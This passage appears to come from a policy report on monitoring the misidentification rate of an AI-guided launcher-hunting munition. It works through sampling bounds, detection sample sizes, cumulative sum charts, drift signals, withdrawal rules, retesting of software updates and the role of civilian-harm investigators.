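A change in the error rate in the field is hard to interpret, because the rate also depends on how many real targets are present. Suppose 98 of every 100 attacks hit real launchers and 2 hit something else. If the enemy withdraws half its launchers and nothing else changes, there will be about 49 correct attacks for every 2 wrong ones. The share of wrong attacks rises from 2 to about 4 per cent, although the software is no worse at telling launchers from other objects.

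Testers can separate the two explanations only if they also have records of rejected objects. A munition with a working data link could send back a random sample of the images it rejected. If a munition can't send images, a reconnaissance aircraft could carry the same sensor and run the same software silently over the same area. Analysts would then label a random sample of the images without seeing the software's answers.

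The attacks that units assess are not a random sample. Complaints from residents lead investigators to likely mistakes, which raises the observed error rate. Units may never assess attacks deep in enemy territory, which can raise or lower the rate.

### How unassessed attacks widen the range

Suppose a force makes 1,000 attacks with the launcher-hunting munition and assesses 600 of them. It finds that 12 were misidentifications, so the observed rate is 2 per cent. As with the unfilmed strikes in Ukraine, the other 400 could all have been correct or all have been wrong. If m is the number of misidentifications found, u the number of unassessed attacks and N the total, then:

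lowest possible rate = m / N = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2 per cent

highest possible rate = (m + u) / N = 412 / 1,000 = 41.2 per cent

More attacks won't narrow the range if the force keeps assessing the same share. With 10,000 attacks, 6,000 assessments and 120 misidentifications, the range is still 1.2 to 41.2 per cent.

Inspecting a random sample of the unassessed attacks does so quickly:

| Unassessed attacks inspected at random | Misidentifications found | Range for all 1,000 attacks |
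|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.2% to 41.2% |
| 50 | 2 | 1.4% to 6.7% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.6% to 5.2% |

The last two rows give 95 per cent confidence ranges, and the best estimate in both is 2.8 per cent. The first 50 inspections remove most of the uncertainty, so a force with few investigators gains more from sending them to 50 random sites than from re-examining attacks it has already assessed.

Investigators have to visit every site in the sample, including those that are hard to reach. If they can reach only 40 of the 50, they should not replace the other 10 with easier sites. If they find 2 misidentifications at those 40, the full sample contains between 2 and 12, which puts the overall rate between 2.8 and 10.8 per cent before allowing for sampling error. A later satellite image or a call to a local resident may settle some of the missing cases.

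### How slowly a change becomes visible

Suppose the true share of wrong attacks doubles from 2 to 4 per cent. Detecting this takes about 390 assessed attacks if testers want an 80 per cent chance of noticing the rise and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The usual approximation is:

n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old rate, 0.02, and p₁ the new one, 0.04. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5 per cent false alarm risk and the 80 per cent chance of detection. The formula treats the old rate as known exactly and the assessed attacks as representative, so the real number would be higher.

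If the force makes ten attacks a week and assesses six of them, collecting 390 assessments takes 65 weeks. By then it will have made 650 attacks, about 26 of them on the wrong object at the new error rate.

Large increases in the error rate show up sooner than small ones. A jump from 2 to 10 per cent would take about 40 assessed attacks to detect, while a doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would take about 8,000. A doubling can therefore go unnoticed for longer in a weapon that starts with a low error rate.

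Waiting for a fixed number of assessments wastes information, but running a test at the 5 per cent significance level every week would cause far too many false alarms. A cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control, avoids both problems. To detect a doubling of the error rate from 2 per cent, testers add 0.69 to a running score for each misidentification and subtract 0.02 for each correct attack, never letting the score fall below zero. Correct attacks bring the score back down between widely spaced errors, while a cluster of errors pushes it up. With the alarm set at a score of 3, the chart would take roughly 300 assessed attacks on average to detect the doubling. If the rate stayed at 2 per cent, it would give a false alarm about once every 3,000 attacks.

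### Earlier warning signs

Testers can get faster warnings from data that don't depend on inspecting wrecks. These data can show that the weapon is operating in conditions unlike those in its tests, though they don't measure misidentification.

One sign that the error rate may have changed is a shift in the inputs. Testers can compare the brightness, contrast or network-extracted features of recent images with those of the test images. Snow would change all three within a day but might barely raise the error rate, while a well-made decoy that hardly changes the average image could raise it a great deal.

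The software's confidence scores are also easy to monitor. If more objects start scoring just above the attack threshold, the software may be performing poorly on something new. However, an unfamiliar tractor can get a high score, so steady scores are weak evidence that nothing has changed.

Operators' rejections measure error more directly. If operators normally reject 10 per cent of nominations, detecting a rise to 15 per cent would take about 250 nominations by the same formula, or five days at 50 a day. The rise may mean that the software has got worse, that there are fewer real targets, or that a new shift of operators is more careful. A fall in rejections can also be a bad sign if tired operators are approving everything.

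Watching many signs produces many false alarms. If a programme checks 20 independent signs every day and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, it should expect about six false alarms a month. Staff who see that many will learn to ignore them. The first response to an alarm should therefore be a quick check, such as having analysts label a few hundred recent images chosen at random.

### When to restrict, retest or withdraw

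A programme should decide on its responses before fielding, when it isn't yet under pressure to keep a popular weapon in use. If its approval assumed that no more than 3 per cent of attacks would hit the wrong object, its rules might look like this:

| What monitoring finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A shift in inputs, confidence or rejections | Label a random sample of recent images within days |
| A region, season or decoy that the tests did not cover | Restrict the weapon to tested conditions until new tests are complete |
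| A range that includes 3 per cent | Restrict use and inspect more attacks at random |
| A range entirely above 3 per cent | Withdraw that version |
| A confirmed attack on an ambulance or school bus | Suspend use in similar places until investigators find the cause |

The third rule matters because if a programme acted only on proof that a weapon had exceeded the limit, inspecting fewer attacks would make withdrawal less likely. With 400 attacks unassessed, the error rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 41.2 per cent, which doesn't prove that the weapon has exceeded the limit.

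Commanders could fairly object that this rule takes away a useful weapon on suspicion, and that troops may replace it with something less accurate. Instead of withdrawing the weapon, the force could shrink the search area, keep the munition away from roads or require an operator to approve each target. The directive's ethical principles also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. For munitions already in storage with several units, this means knowing which version each one carries.

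### Retesting after frequent updates

Frequent updates can leave too little time to measure any one version. If developers release new software every two weeks and the force assesses six attacks a week, each version gets 12 assessed attacks. Even if all 12 are correct, the true error rate could be as high as 22 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Pooling results across versions gives a larger sample but can hide a version with a high error rate.

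Showing that the probability of a false report is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a false report, so fully testing 26 versions a year would take about 78,000 encounters. Repeated testing also gives bad software more chances to pass. A version that misidentifies exactly 1 in 1,000 objects has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If developers submit 26 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 74 per cent.

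An easier check is to run the old and new versions on the same recordings of civilian objects. If they disagree about 25 objects out of 3,000, analysts can concentrate on those 25. This works well for finding new errors on familiar traffic, but it misses errors on objects absent from the recordings. Testers also have to replace the recordings regularly, as with any test set.

Under the directive, testers are to use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. This makes frequent retesting practical, but simulation can't reveal that a weapon attacks milk tankers if the simulator doesn't include them. A sensible compromise is to test small corrections on recordings and in simulation, group larger changes into a few releases a year, and give each of those releases a captive flight test over current traffic. An urgent correction could go out sooner, with tighter limits on where units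 may use the updated weapon.

### Civilian-harm investigators as a source of ground truth

Any error rate based on assessed attacks requires someone outside the attacking unit to establish what the weapon hit. Civilian-harm investigators can compare the strike log with later images, hospital records and residents' accounts.

The Pentagon expanded this work from 2022, and Congress required it by law to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In March 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the centre and the policy office responsible for reducing and responding to civilian harm. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell, July 2026) argued that senators' proposals on military AI still left important gaps in protecting civilians.

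Cuts to investigations may not change the reported error rate. If the force in the earlier example could assess only 200 of its 1,000 attacks and found 4 misidentifications, it would still report 2 per cent, but the possible range for the true rate would widen to between 0.4 and 80.4 per cent.

Journalists, aid groups and UN missions can supply some of the missing evidence. They usually investigate attacks that someone has reported as harmful, so they are good at finding errors but can't tell how common they are. They also rarely know which software version a munition carried or what its sensor recorded. The armed force has to match their findings with its own logs to trace a wrong attack to a software fault.
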